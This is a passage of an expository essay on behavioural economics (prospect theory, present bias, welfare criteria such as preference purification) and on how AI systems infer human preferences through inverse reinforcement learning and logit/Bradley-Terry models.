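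Suppose a person is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The expected gain is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25, so someone who cared only about average winnings would accept. Under prospect theory, the gain has a value of 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, which contributes 34.6. The loss has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454, which contributes −58.8. The total is about −24, which is lower than the value of 0 for refusing, so the person refuses.

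This refusal depends heavily on the figure of 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower figures from later reviews, including 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles and between 1.49 and 1.73 from 33 studies of brand choice. If we put 1.31 into the formula and change nothing else, the bet is worth about +0.4 and the person narrowly accepts it. The formula was only approximate even in the original experiment. It implies that people will accept an even chance of losing $100 once the prize reaches about $274, but the median student asked for only $202.

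For gambles with only gains or only losses, the students' answers formed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance of winning it at only $78. A 95% chance of losing $100 seemed about as bad as losing $84 for certain, while a 5% chance seemed as bad as losing $8. So people took risks for unlikely gains and to escape likely losses, but avoided risk when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

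The same formulas reproduce the disease problem if, for illustration, we treat lives like dollars. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106 and the gamble has a value of 94. When they are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain has a value of −439 and the gamble is less bad at −353. The preference switches only because the reference point moves from everyone dying to nobody dying. Tversky and Kahneman admit that "no formal theory of framing is available", so anyone using the formulas has to supply the reference point.

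Allais's choices fit less well. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds about ten times as much weight as going from 10% to 11%, which is in the right direction. But the 1992 estimates, which came from gambles of at most $400, still imply that people would turn down the certain million for the gamble. To explain why people take the million, the value of money would have to level off much more sharply at such large sums.

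### Plans that change when the time comes

Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would also rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If they could choose again after 30 days, they would take the $100 instead of waiting. Standard models use exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under these models, someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow should also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31, because the extra wait is one day in both cases.

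Hyperbolic discounting allows the reversal by making the value of a reward fall steeply at first and more slowly later. In its simplest form, a reward of A dollars after D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today, where k measures impatience. With k at 0.2, tomorrow's $110 is worth about $92 today, so the person takes the immediate $100. When both rewards are moved 30 days later, the $100 is worth about $14.30 today and the $110 about $15.30, so the person plans to wait for the $110.

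These numbers imply extreme impatience, since $100 in a month is worth only about $14 today. Any k high enough to produce this reversal makes that $100 worth less than $25. Economists often prefer a formula that multiplies the value of every delayed reward by one extra factor. If that factor is 0.9 and there is no other discounting, tomorrow's $110 is worth $99, so the person takes $100 now. When both rewards are a month further away, they are worth $90 and $99, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one.

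This extra weight on the present is called present bias. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence of it in how people schedule tasks, manage their money and keep to medical treatment. A smoker with present bias could sincerely plan every week to quit the following Monday. An assistant that asked the smoker on Friday whether to buy cigarettes on Monday would then get a different answer than if it asked on Monday morning.

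### Choosing, enjoying and wanting

Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure. Later economists dropped pleasure from the definition, but Kahneman wanted to study it again. He distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. The two would match if people chose whatever would feel best.

In 1993 Kahneman and three colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men endured the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more, during which the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When the researchers asked the men which trial they would repeat, 69% picked the longer one, even though it involved more pain. Kahneman proposed that people choose based on their memory of an experience, which depends mostly on its worst moment and its end.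 Choices could therefore be a poor guide even to which of two experiences hurts less.

Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate in the brain comes from the work of the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, which gives researchers a measure of liking that does not depend on choice. Rats that had lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would starve in front of food. But when researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as before. Electrically stimulating part of the brain made rats eat eagerly without showing more signs of pleasure.

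Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that addictive drugs make the system for wanting more sensitive, so that craving can grow while pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why a smoker might buy a packet every day but enjoy few of the cigarettes. The theory draws heavily on animal experiments, and we can't use it to determine what any particular smoker feels. But if it is even roughly right, a purchase record mainly measures wanting.

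### Three views of what a preference is

Behavioural economists describe all of this as research on preferences, but they mean different things by the word. The economist Ryan Oprea, in a reply to the research-methods blog Data Colada, mentions "a long-running ambivalence in the literature" about what prospect theory describes. The answer makes a large difference to how we interpret the refusal to risk $100 for an even chance of $150.

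Many researchers think people have stable preferences but make errors when acting on them. The person who refuses the bet may really want more money and be willing to accept the risk, but react too strongly to the prospect of a loss. An assistant that knew this would correct for the reaction and take the bet. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards this view. In 1979 they wrote that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", as Wakker (2025) quotes in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. Correcting an error requires recognising it, which is itself difficult.

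Prospect theory could also describe what people care about. Someone may simply mind losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning $150. Their preferences are then stable but have an unusual shape, and an assistant should respect them by turning down a bet with those stakes. Economists can treat other behaviour the same way. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) scores each lottery by its expected utility minus λ times a measure of its complexity. A person with a positive λ prefers simpler lotteries, and one with a negative λ prefers more complex ones. Avoiding complexity is a matter of taste in this model, though another researcher might say that people misjudge lotteries they find hard to evaluate.

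Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from preference reversals. He argued that people often have no ranking for an experimenter to discover, and that they construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Kanwal and Tran review evidence for this and describe measurement as shaping preferences. They also cite studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most commonly when their initial preference was weak. If the bettor had no attitude to the bet before someone offered it, an assistant cannot recover one by correcting errors. It could only ask the bettor, whose answer might depend on how the question was put.

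All three views could be right about different choices. Few people construct a preference for tea over coffee each time they are offered a drink, but many may well construct one when choosing between two unfamiliar gambles. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles in two sessions, their answers had an average correlation of 0.55. That is too high for answers invented afresh each time, but low enough that error or construction could account for much of the variation.

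### Does the evidence favour one of them?

The patterns are well established. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currency. The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts between them, although some effects were smaller. The patterns were therefore not peculiar to students in the 1970s. But all three views allow for these patterns, so the replication doesn't help us choose between them.

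Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate feelings about risk from errors of evaluation by removing the risk. Subjects saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In a lottery, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In what Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Anyone who prefers more money should value that mirror at $22.50, whatever they think of risk.

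Subjects nevertheless undervalued mirrors like this one and overvalued those with few full boxes, as they did with lotteries. Averaged across tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from expected value in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, subjects would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes consists of mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out.

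Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, report a similar result for delay. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged when they gave people similar calculations about payments that involved no delay. Experiments with money may therefore overstate how much impatience contributes to the pattern. This explanation doesn't extend to the smoker's craving, because someone reaching for a cigarette isn't calculating the present value of a payment.

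Another of Oprea's experiments supports Slovic's view at least as well as it supports a theory of errors. Subjects named their valuations instead of picking from a list of prices, which changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Oprea attributes this to shallow rules of thumb that are sensitive to small details of the task.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and pointed out that 75% of subjects had made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

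Confusion can produce the same pattern of answers that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give an average answer of about $12.50, which is far above the correct $2.50 for 10 full boxes and far below the correct $22.50 for 90. They will seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even though they have no attitude to either.

Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were there to teach the task, and that subjects' error rates fell sharply as they went through them. The critics' result depended on using the median. Even among subjects who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained about as strong.

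Both calculations can be correct. The typical subject who understood the questions valued the mirrors properly, but enough others made large errors to move the average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people treat lotteries and mirrors alike. Some people who understand the task may still make systematic mistakes, though a few careless answers can also distort an average.

Simpler experiments, which should reduce the confusion, have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically when they chose between only two options. George Wu, one of the four critics, ran another two-option experiment and found large differences. According to Data Colada, Wu's subjects took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

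The largest test so far goes against Oprea's interpretation. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) collected 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 subjects, in tasks with and without risk. They studied reluctance to take small risks and a variant of the Allais paradox, in which people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Some subjects had mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. When the researchers highlighted the absence of risk, or looked only at tasks that subjects had understood, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones.

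Risk itself therefore probably explains much of these patterns. Some of the risky choices may still have been mistakes, because the same researchers found that checking people's understanding missed many of the objective errors in the riskless tasks, and it may well miss errors in the risky tasks too.

Wakker objects that Kahneman and Tversky never limited their ideas to risk. They based them on general features of perception, such as the way people notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels. He argues that finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports prospect theory as a description of behaviour. He thinks readers missed this because Oprea reserves "preference" for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, while economists commonly mean revealed preference. Someone who refuses the $150 bet has a preference against it in the common sense, but may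 have made a mistake in Oprea's sense.

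## Can behavioural economics tell a mistake from a value?

Suppose an AI agent manages the money of the person who refused an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. It should refuse such bets if the person cares that much about losses, but accept them if the refusal was a mistake. The choice matters more when similar bets keep coming. Someone who accepted 100 of them would gain $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing money overall.

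In both cases, the agent could predict every refusal correctly using the same formula with the same loss-aversion factor of 2.25. The factor measures how heavily losses weigh in the person's choices, not how heavily they should weigh. Observing more choices of the same kind would only make that measurement more precise.

Economists face this gap when they evaluate policies. Reck and Seibold (2026) studied German workers, who treat the official retirement age as a reference point when deciding when to stop work. Their formulas for a policy's welfare effect require both estimates from behaviour and a judgement about whether this reference dependence is a bias. Economists cannot derive that judgement from estimates of how workers respond to the official age.

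Some mistakes are easy to recognise. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy markets where several suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Presumably everyone would rather pay less for the same energy, so price provides a standard that doesn't depend on what the customer thinks. They contrast this with a 1990 experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned one wanted $7.12 to sell it. Loss aversion explains the gap, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The refused bet looks more like the mug case, because it also seems to lack an independent standard for deciding which choice is the mistake.

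### Using only the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without any theory of what the person really wants. They describe a choice situation by its options and an "ancillary condition", such as the order of display, which may affect the choice but which the evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. This is close to what psychologists call a frame. They count option x as better for the person than option y, written x P* y, if and only if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available.

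Suppose a cafeteria customer always takes the first dish on the counter. When the cake comes first he takes it, although he could have had fruit, so we cannot write "fruit P* cake". When the fruit comes first he takes that, so we cannot write "cake P* fruit" either. The relation leaves the two unranked, so it doesn't help the cafeteria's director decide which to put first. If the customer skipped the liver even when it came first, cake and fruit would both rank above it.

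We could try to remove the conflict by describing the options more finely, as with Erna's apple, so that "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" count as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a situation goes into the description of the options, each option appears in only one situation, and we can't use past choices to learn about any other. The problem is worse for someone choosing on another person's behalf, because nobody else can choose "cake that I chose on Monday" for me.

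One attraction of the relation is that it never forms a cycle. If A P* B, B P* C and C P* A all held, a person offered all three would have to choose one while something supposedly better was available, which the definition rules out. The stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must still pick one stamp when offered all three. If she picks A, the relation ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

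Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* never ranks an option above one the person chose when both were available. Any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. To say that the fruit is better than the cake, an evaluator therefore has to set aside some of the customer's choices.

P* can also mislead where it does give a ranking. Someone who never notices the cheaper of two identical medicines will always buy the more expensive one, and P* will rank it higher. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, cites a proof that, in one model of limited attention, an analyst using P* would misread people's preferences. Likewise, if our bettor refuses the bet however it is described, P* ranks refusing above accepting, even if every refusal is the same mistake.

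Bernheim and Rangel allow evaluators to discard "suspect" choices, meaning those in which the person misperceived the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in non-suspect ones. To show that a situation is suspect, an evaluator could use evidence from outside the choice, such as a test of what the person knew or the fact that the room was too dark to read in.

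This works well for the pedestrian but helps little with the cafeteria customer, who saw both dishes and took the nearer one without misperceiving anything. The bettor, who knows the odds and the stakes, has not misperceived anything either.

Asking people which of their choices should count may not settle the question. A smoker may leave cigarettes out of Monday's order when asked on Friday, then buy them on Monday. Some would trust Friday's choice because craving did not affect it, while others would trust Monday's because only then does the smoker fully appreciate what a cigarette is worth. Bernheim and Rangel note that any question about which choice should prevail has to come before Monday, so the smoker would again be answering at a distance from the craving. The answer would be another choice made under Friday's conditions, so it gives no independent reason to prefer Friday's choice.

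### Reconstructing the choice without the error

Most behavioural economists who advise on policy want a more definite answer. Their usual method is preference purification, which corrects a person's choices for supposed errors to recover the preferences behind them. The cafeteria example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) made the approach famous. They argue that the director cannot just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the display. In their view, she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

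Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker gave a numerical version in 2001. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about gambles between states of health. The patient's answers don't fit any utility function. Bleichrodt and colleagues would have the doctor fit prospect theory to the answers, since it describes how people choose. They regard loss aversion and decision weights as bias, so the doctor then removes loss aversion and replaces the decision weights with true probabilities. The doctor uses the resulting model to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

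On Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, which include the factor of 2.25, the refused bet was worth about −24. If we set the factor to 1 and give the gain and the loss their true weights of 0.5, the value becomes 0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 57.5, or about +12, and the agent accepts. The same correction raises the value of a 95% chance of $100 from $78, the median student's valuation, to about $94. An agent following the purified formula would therefore pay $90 for this gamble on behalf of someone who would not have paid $80.

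The agent can act on this only because we decided in advance that loss aversion and decision weights are errors. Someone who thinks people reasonably mind losses more than gains would keep the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. The formula fits the choices equally well under either view.

### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose perfectly consistent preferences would show in behaviour if faulty psychology did not interfere. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent. Economists describe in detail how attention and emotion distort choices, but they assume without explanation that undistorted reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

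Their main argument uses the cafeteria, where Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent. To find out what he "really" prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, knowledge of every published fact and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to rank them, because perfect calculation would settle the matter only if there were a correct formula for trading health against pleasure, and neither economics nor psychology provides one. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish. He would break no rule of good reasoning by taking it, so his choice could depend on the display just as Joe's does.

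A defender of purification could insist that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, but this would not help the director find out what Joe prefers. SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and that preference would hardly be Joe's.

Infante and colleagues doubt that it helps to identify the inner agent with the slow, deliberate thinking that Kahneman called System 2, and the faulty psychology with the fast, automatic System 1. The automatic processes evolved earlier, and deliberate thinking seems to have developed to support them when they run into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

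They also ask where the error lies in the choices that Bleichrodt and colleagues correct. Prospect theory gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5%, but someone who is told that a prize has a 1% chance will presumably still say 1% when asked. That person chooses as if they held a false belief about the odds, but only by comparison with expected utility theory, which they may never have been trying to follow.

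### What the purifiers can say

Defenders usually deny that they need an inner agent. What someone would choose if they were better informed is an ordinary question, and we can often answer it without supposing that a second mind already holds the answer. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare can consist in satisfying informed preferences despite the objection about inner rational agents. A purifier could also concede that some context-dependent preferences are true preferences, and correct the rest.

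Experimental evidence supports the view that people regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave subjects a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit.

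This is much better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the subjects corrected their own choices. But it doesn't always show which choice was the mistake. Savage made the inconsistent pair of choices when he first saw Allais's problems, in a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. To resolve the conflict, he imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every gamble. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he ignored them. The other 11 gave him a choice between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second. He had added a third question and decided to trust his answer to it. Infante and colleagues accept that he was entitled to do this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

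Bleichrodt and colleagues defend purification more modestly. They acknowledge that the existence of "true underlying preferences" is controversial, but argue that a doctor still has to act when the patient is unconscious. Infante and colleagues do not object to purification on these terms, which they call regularisation. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to assign one home to a person who has two, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. Similarly, the doctor can adjust the survey answers to fit a usable model without claiming that the adjusted version was in the patient's mind.

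That seems the right way to understand an AI agent that corrects its user's choices with a formula. Using the formula may well be the best the agent can do when it cannot ask the user. But if the user later objects that they did mind losing the $100, the agent has no grounds for telling them they were mistaken.

### Assumptions that let a mistake show

The energy tariffs suggest another approach, which is to look for situations where almost everyone agrees about what a person wants. Kőszegi and Rabin build a method on this in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They first argue that choices alone never reveal welfare, even if people are perfectly rational, because how well off someone is may depend on the options they had as well as the one they took. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if someone imposed the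 death and left no choice. No observed choice could refute this. We reject it because it is absurd, so we are relying on an assumption about people as well as on their choices.

If everyone has to make such assumptions anyway, we may as well pick ones that let mistakes show. The method has three steps:

1. Assume something minimal about preferences, such as that a person wants more money and doesn't care how a coin lands. Their bets then reveal what they believe.
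2. Compare those beliefs with the true probabilities.
3. If they differ, look for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere, and use it to work out what the person wants.

*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) gives an example with a fair coin. After seeing three heads, a woman turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, although it is worth $2.50 less on average. After three tails she does the reverse, and if she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She is far more likely to believe that a tail is "due" after several heads, which is the gambler's fallacy, than to have a peculiar taste for betting against streaks. If she cares only about her average winnings, her bet after three heads makes sense only if she thinks the chance of tails is above about 54%.

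Knowing this, we can learn more from her other choices. Again after three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more. A program that assumed she understood coins could not explain her choices. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, her behaviour reveals her preference even though it doesn't implement it.

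The method has limits even with beliefs about events. An investor who would lose money in a crash may bet on one as insurance, without thinking it likely. The method also detects no mistake in the refused bet, because the person correctly believes the coin is fair. If they are making a mistake, it must be about something else, perhaps how bad they would feel after losing.

Mistakes about oneself are harder to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but who asks for anaesthetic during labour. She has clearly mispredicted her own behaviour. Her later choice is the better guide to her preferences if she could not imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she still wanted a birth without anaesthetic and could not hold out. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can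 distinguish these explanations by looking for other predictions on which they differ, as they would with any two theories.

The smoker who plans on Friday to quit on Monday presents the same difficulty. A study of heroin addicts, which Kőszegi and Rabin cite, suggests that people underestimate cravings they are not currently feeling. The addicts all priced a future dose of a heroin substitute, which they would take at the same time and in the same state. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who had gone without, although all had years of experience of craving. By analogy, the smoker on Friday probably underestimates how hard Monday will be, which makes the plan unrealistic but is no reason to think quitting is a bad idea.

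### Can brain data decide?

If behaviour fits two explanations, brain measurements might show which is correct. Bernheim and Rangel hoped for something like this with addiction. They argued that repeated drug use causes the brain's reward-forecasting system to malfunction around drug-related cues, so an evaluator should disregard choices made when those cues are present.

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, examines when such an inference is legitimate. On one theory, smokers are rational addicts who foresee the consequences and find smoking worthwhile. On a rival theory, cues such as a cigarette display trigger purchases that work against the smoker's long-run goals. Both theories can predict the same pattern of starting to smoke, the same response to an expected price rise and even the same stated wish to quit.

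They may still imply different brain activity. Some dopamine neurons appear to signal a prediction error, which models of learning write as

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is how much reward the person expects from a situation, and γ discounts future reward. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected. If the two theories imply different errors for the same purchases, a good enough measurement could in principle show which is right. Zhu shows that this requires, among other things, testing both theories in the same environment and fixing in advance how the error relates to the measured signal. Existing studies of adolescent smokers do not meet these conditions. Much of the evidence comes from animals or from people looking at smoking cues in a scanner, rather than from people deciding whether to buy cigarettes.

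Even perfect measurements would leave the welfare question open. Suppose each choice maximises a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

U = λ × long-run + (1 − λ) × short-run

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a cue is present. Brain data could help us estimate λ, and might show it dropping sharply at the shop counter. But the standard we use to judge whether the smoker is better off does not affect the smoker's choices or brain signals. If we replaced a standard based on long-run utility with one based on short-run utility, every possible observation would be as likely as before. A policy of hiding cigarette displays could then look good by one standard and bad by the other, and we could not use data to choose between the standards.

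The brain evidence could therefore support only part of Bernheim and Rangel's argument. It could show that cues change how the brain forecasts rewards. It would take a further argument about what is good for the smoker to show that this change is a malfunction and that the smoker's calmer choices are the ones that count. Zhu makes the same point about AI systems trained on human feedback. The reward signal in such a system is a quantity in a computation, as dopamine activity is in a brain, and a designer who wants the system to serve its users must separately defend a standard of welfare.

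### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, would rather stop looking for the preferences behind choices. In 2004 he proposed an "opportunity criterion", which judges an arrangement by the options it leaves open to people, whether or not they choose consistently. The cafeteria does well by this criterion if customers can have either the cake or the fruit, and nobody has to find out which one Joe really prefers.

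The proposal changes whom economists are meant to advise. Thaler and Sunstein address a director who wants to do her customers good. Infante and colleagues suggest addressing citizens instead, and treating public officials as the citizens' agents. People who know the display affects what they eat might still want those agents to respect their choices. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's later book, Collins describes the larger aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to.

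But having more options doesn't always make someone better off. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person who would be happier with no candy in the house but would never ask anyone to remove it, because asking would mean admitting weakness. Sugden could accept this, since his criterion isn't meant to measure happiness. The smoker might accept it too, and prefer an assistant that leaves cigarettes on the list to one that decides they are a mistake.

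The harder problem for an AI agent is that people delegate choices to avoid making them. An assistant that lists every option and waits respects its user's opportunities, but the user still has to choose. If the assistant fills the basket itself, it has to include the cigarettes or leave them out, and the opportunity criterion doesn't determine which it should do.

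## Which account of preferences do AI systems use?

Most AI systems that learn from people use the standard account but allow for mistakes. Their designers assume that a person has a utility function and usually picks the option with the highest expected utility. Designers have used prospect theory much less, although one training method is named after Kahneman and Tversky.

### Working backwards from behaviour

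Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They started with behaviour, assumed it was optimal, and looked for a reward function under which it would be.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this method and its counterpart in economics. According to the survey, Ng and Russell wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to find a reward function that could train a machine. Writing a reward function for driving well or clearing a table is hard, but plenty of people can demonstrate these tasks. A program could copy the demonstrations directly, but Ng and Russell thought a reward function would often describe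 the behaviour more compactly, since a driver's thousands of turns may come down to a few concerns such as time and safety.

Suppose a commuter takes a coast road that is five minutes slower than the motorway. If each extra minute reduces the reward by 1 and the view adds v, her choice is optimal whenever v is at least 5, so 6 and 600 both fit. A reward function that gives zero for everything also fits, because it makes every route optimal. Among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell therefore preferred the one that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

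Assuming optimal behaviour becomes a problem when the commuter varies her route. If she takes the motorway one morning in four, both routes must be optimal, so the view must be worth exactly 5. But that doesn't explain why she takes the coast road three times as often. Rawat and Rust note that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that any list of features will miss some of what the person cared about. Researchers therefore turned to models that assign a probability to each choice.

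### Choosing better options more often

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the expected utility of c and β is the rationality parameter. Dividing each of these exponentials by their sum over all the options gives the probabilities. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes more and more certain to choose the best option. With only two options, the formula becomes

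P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the person chooses A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

We can also work backwards from choices to utilities. The commuter takes the coast road on 75% of mornings, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. If β is 1, the coast road's utility is 1.1 higher, so the view is worth 6.1. If β is 2, a utility gap of only 0.55 produces the same behaviour. The choice rate therefore determines only the product of β and the gap. An analyst has to assume a value for β or estimate it from other choices, such as what the commuter does when roadworks slow the motorway.

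For a smoker who buys cigarettes on three days out of four, the same calculation scores buying 1.1 higher than not buying. The result is the same whether the smoker spends the fourth day trying to quit or forgets to go to the shop.

### The same formula in economics and statistics

Economists had been using this formula since at least 1973, when Daniel McFadden derived it from a theory of choice. They call it the logit model, and machine-learning researchers often call it softmax. For two options, the derivation has four steps:

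1. Let the full utility of option A be U(A) + ε(A). The term ε(A) covers everything the analyst cannot observe, such as an errand near the coast road. Option B has a term of its own.
2. The person always takes the option with the higher total. She therefore takes A whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is less than U(A) − U(B).
3. Assume that the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale s. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / s)).
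4. Write β for 1/s, and this is the Boltzmann formula for two options.

Identical formulas can describe quite different people. McFadden's commuter never makes a mistake, and when she takes the motorway she has a reason that the analyst can't see. Some AI researchers interpret those mornings as errors. Similarly, the smoker who didn't buy cigarettes on the fourth day may have had a good reason, or may have meant to buy them and failed. The estimate is 1.1 either way, so an analyst can compute it without deciding which days were mistakes.

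In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons, which researchers have since used to rank chess players and chatbots, among other things. Each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). If we set each strength to exp(β × U) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A, we get the two-option formula again, so Bradley-Terry is the logit model applied to pairs.

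### What economists and AI researchers want from it

Many choices affect what happens later, so both fields replace the utility of an option with its long-run value:

Q(state, action) = r(state, action) + γ × expected value of the next state

Here r is the immediate reward and γ discounts the future. Economists developed models of this kind, called dynamic discrete choice models, in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy, a later form of inverse reinforcement learning, leads to nearly the same equations. It looks for behaviour that matches the observed averages, such as time spent on motorways, and is otherwise as random as possible. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

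The smoker's 1.1 is now a gap in long-run value rather than immediate pleasure. If the smoker ignores the future (γ = 0), the immediate reward for buying is 1.1 higher than for not buying. If the smoker expects today's packet to leave them 3 units worse off tomorrow and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward has to be 1.1 + 2.7 = 3.8 higher. Analysts often assume a value for γ. They also commonly assume that people correctly predict the consequences of their actions, but this is doubtful for a smoker who underestimates future cravings.

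The two fields use the results differently. Economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy and whether it would make them better off. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated the market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

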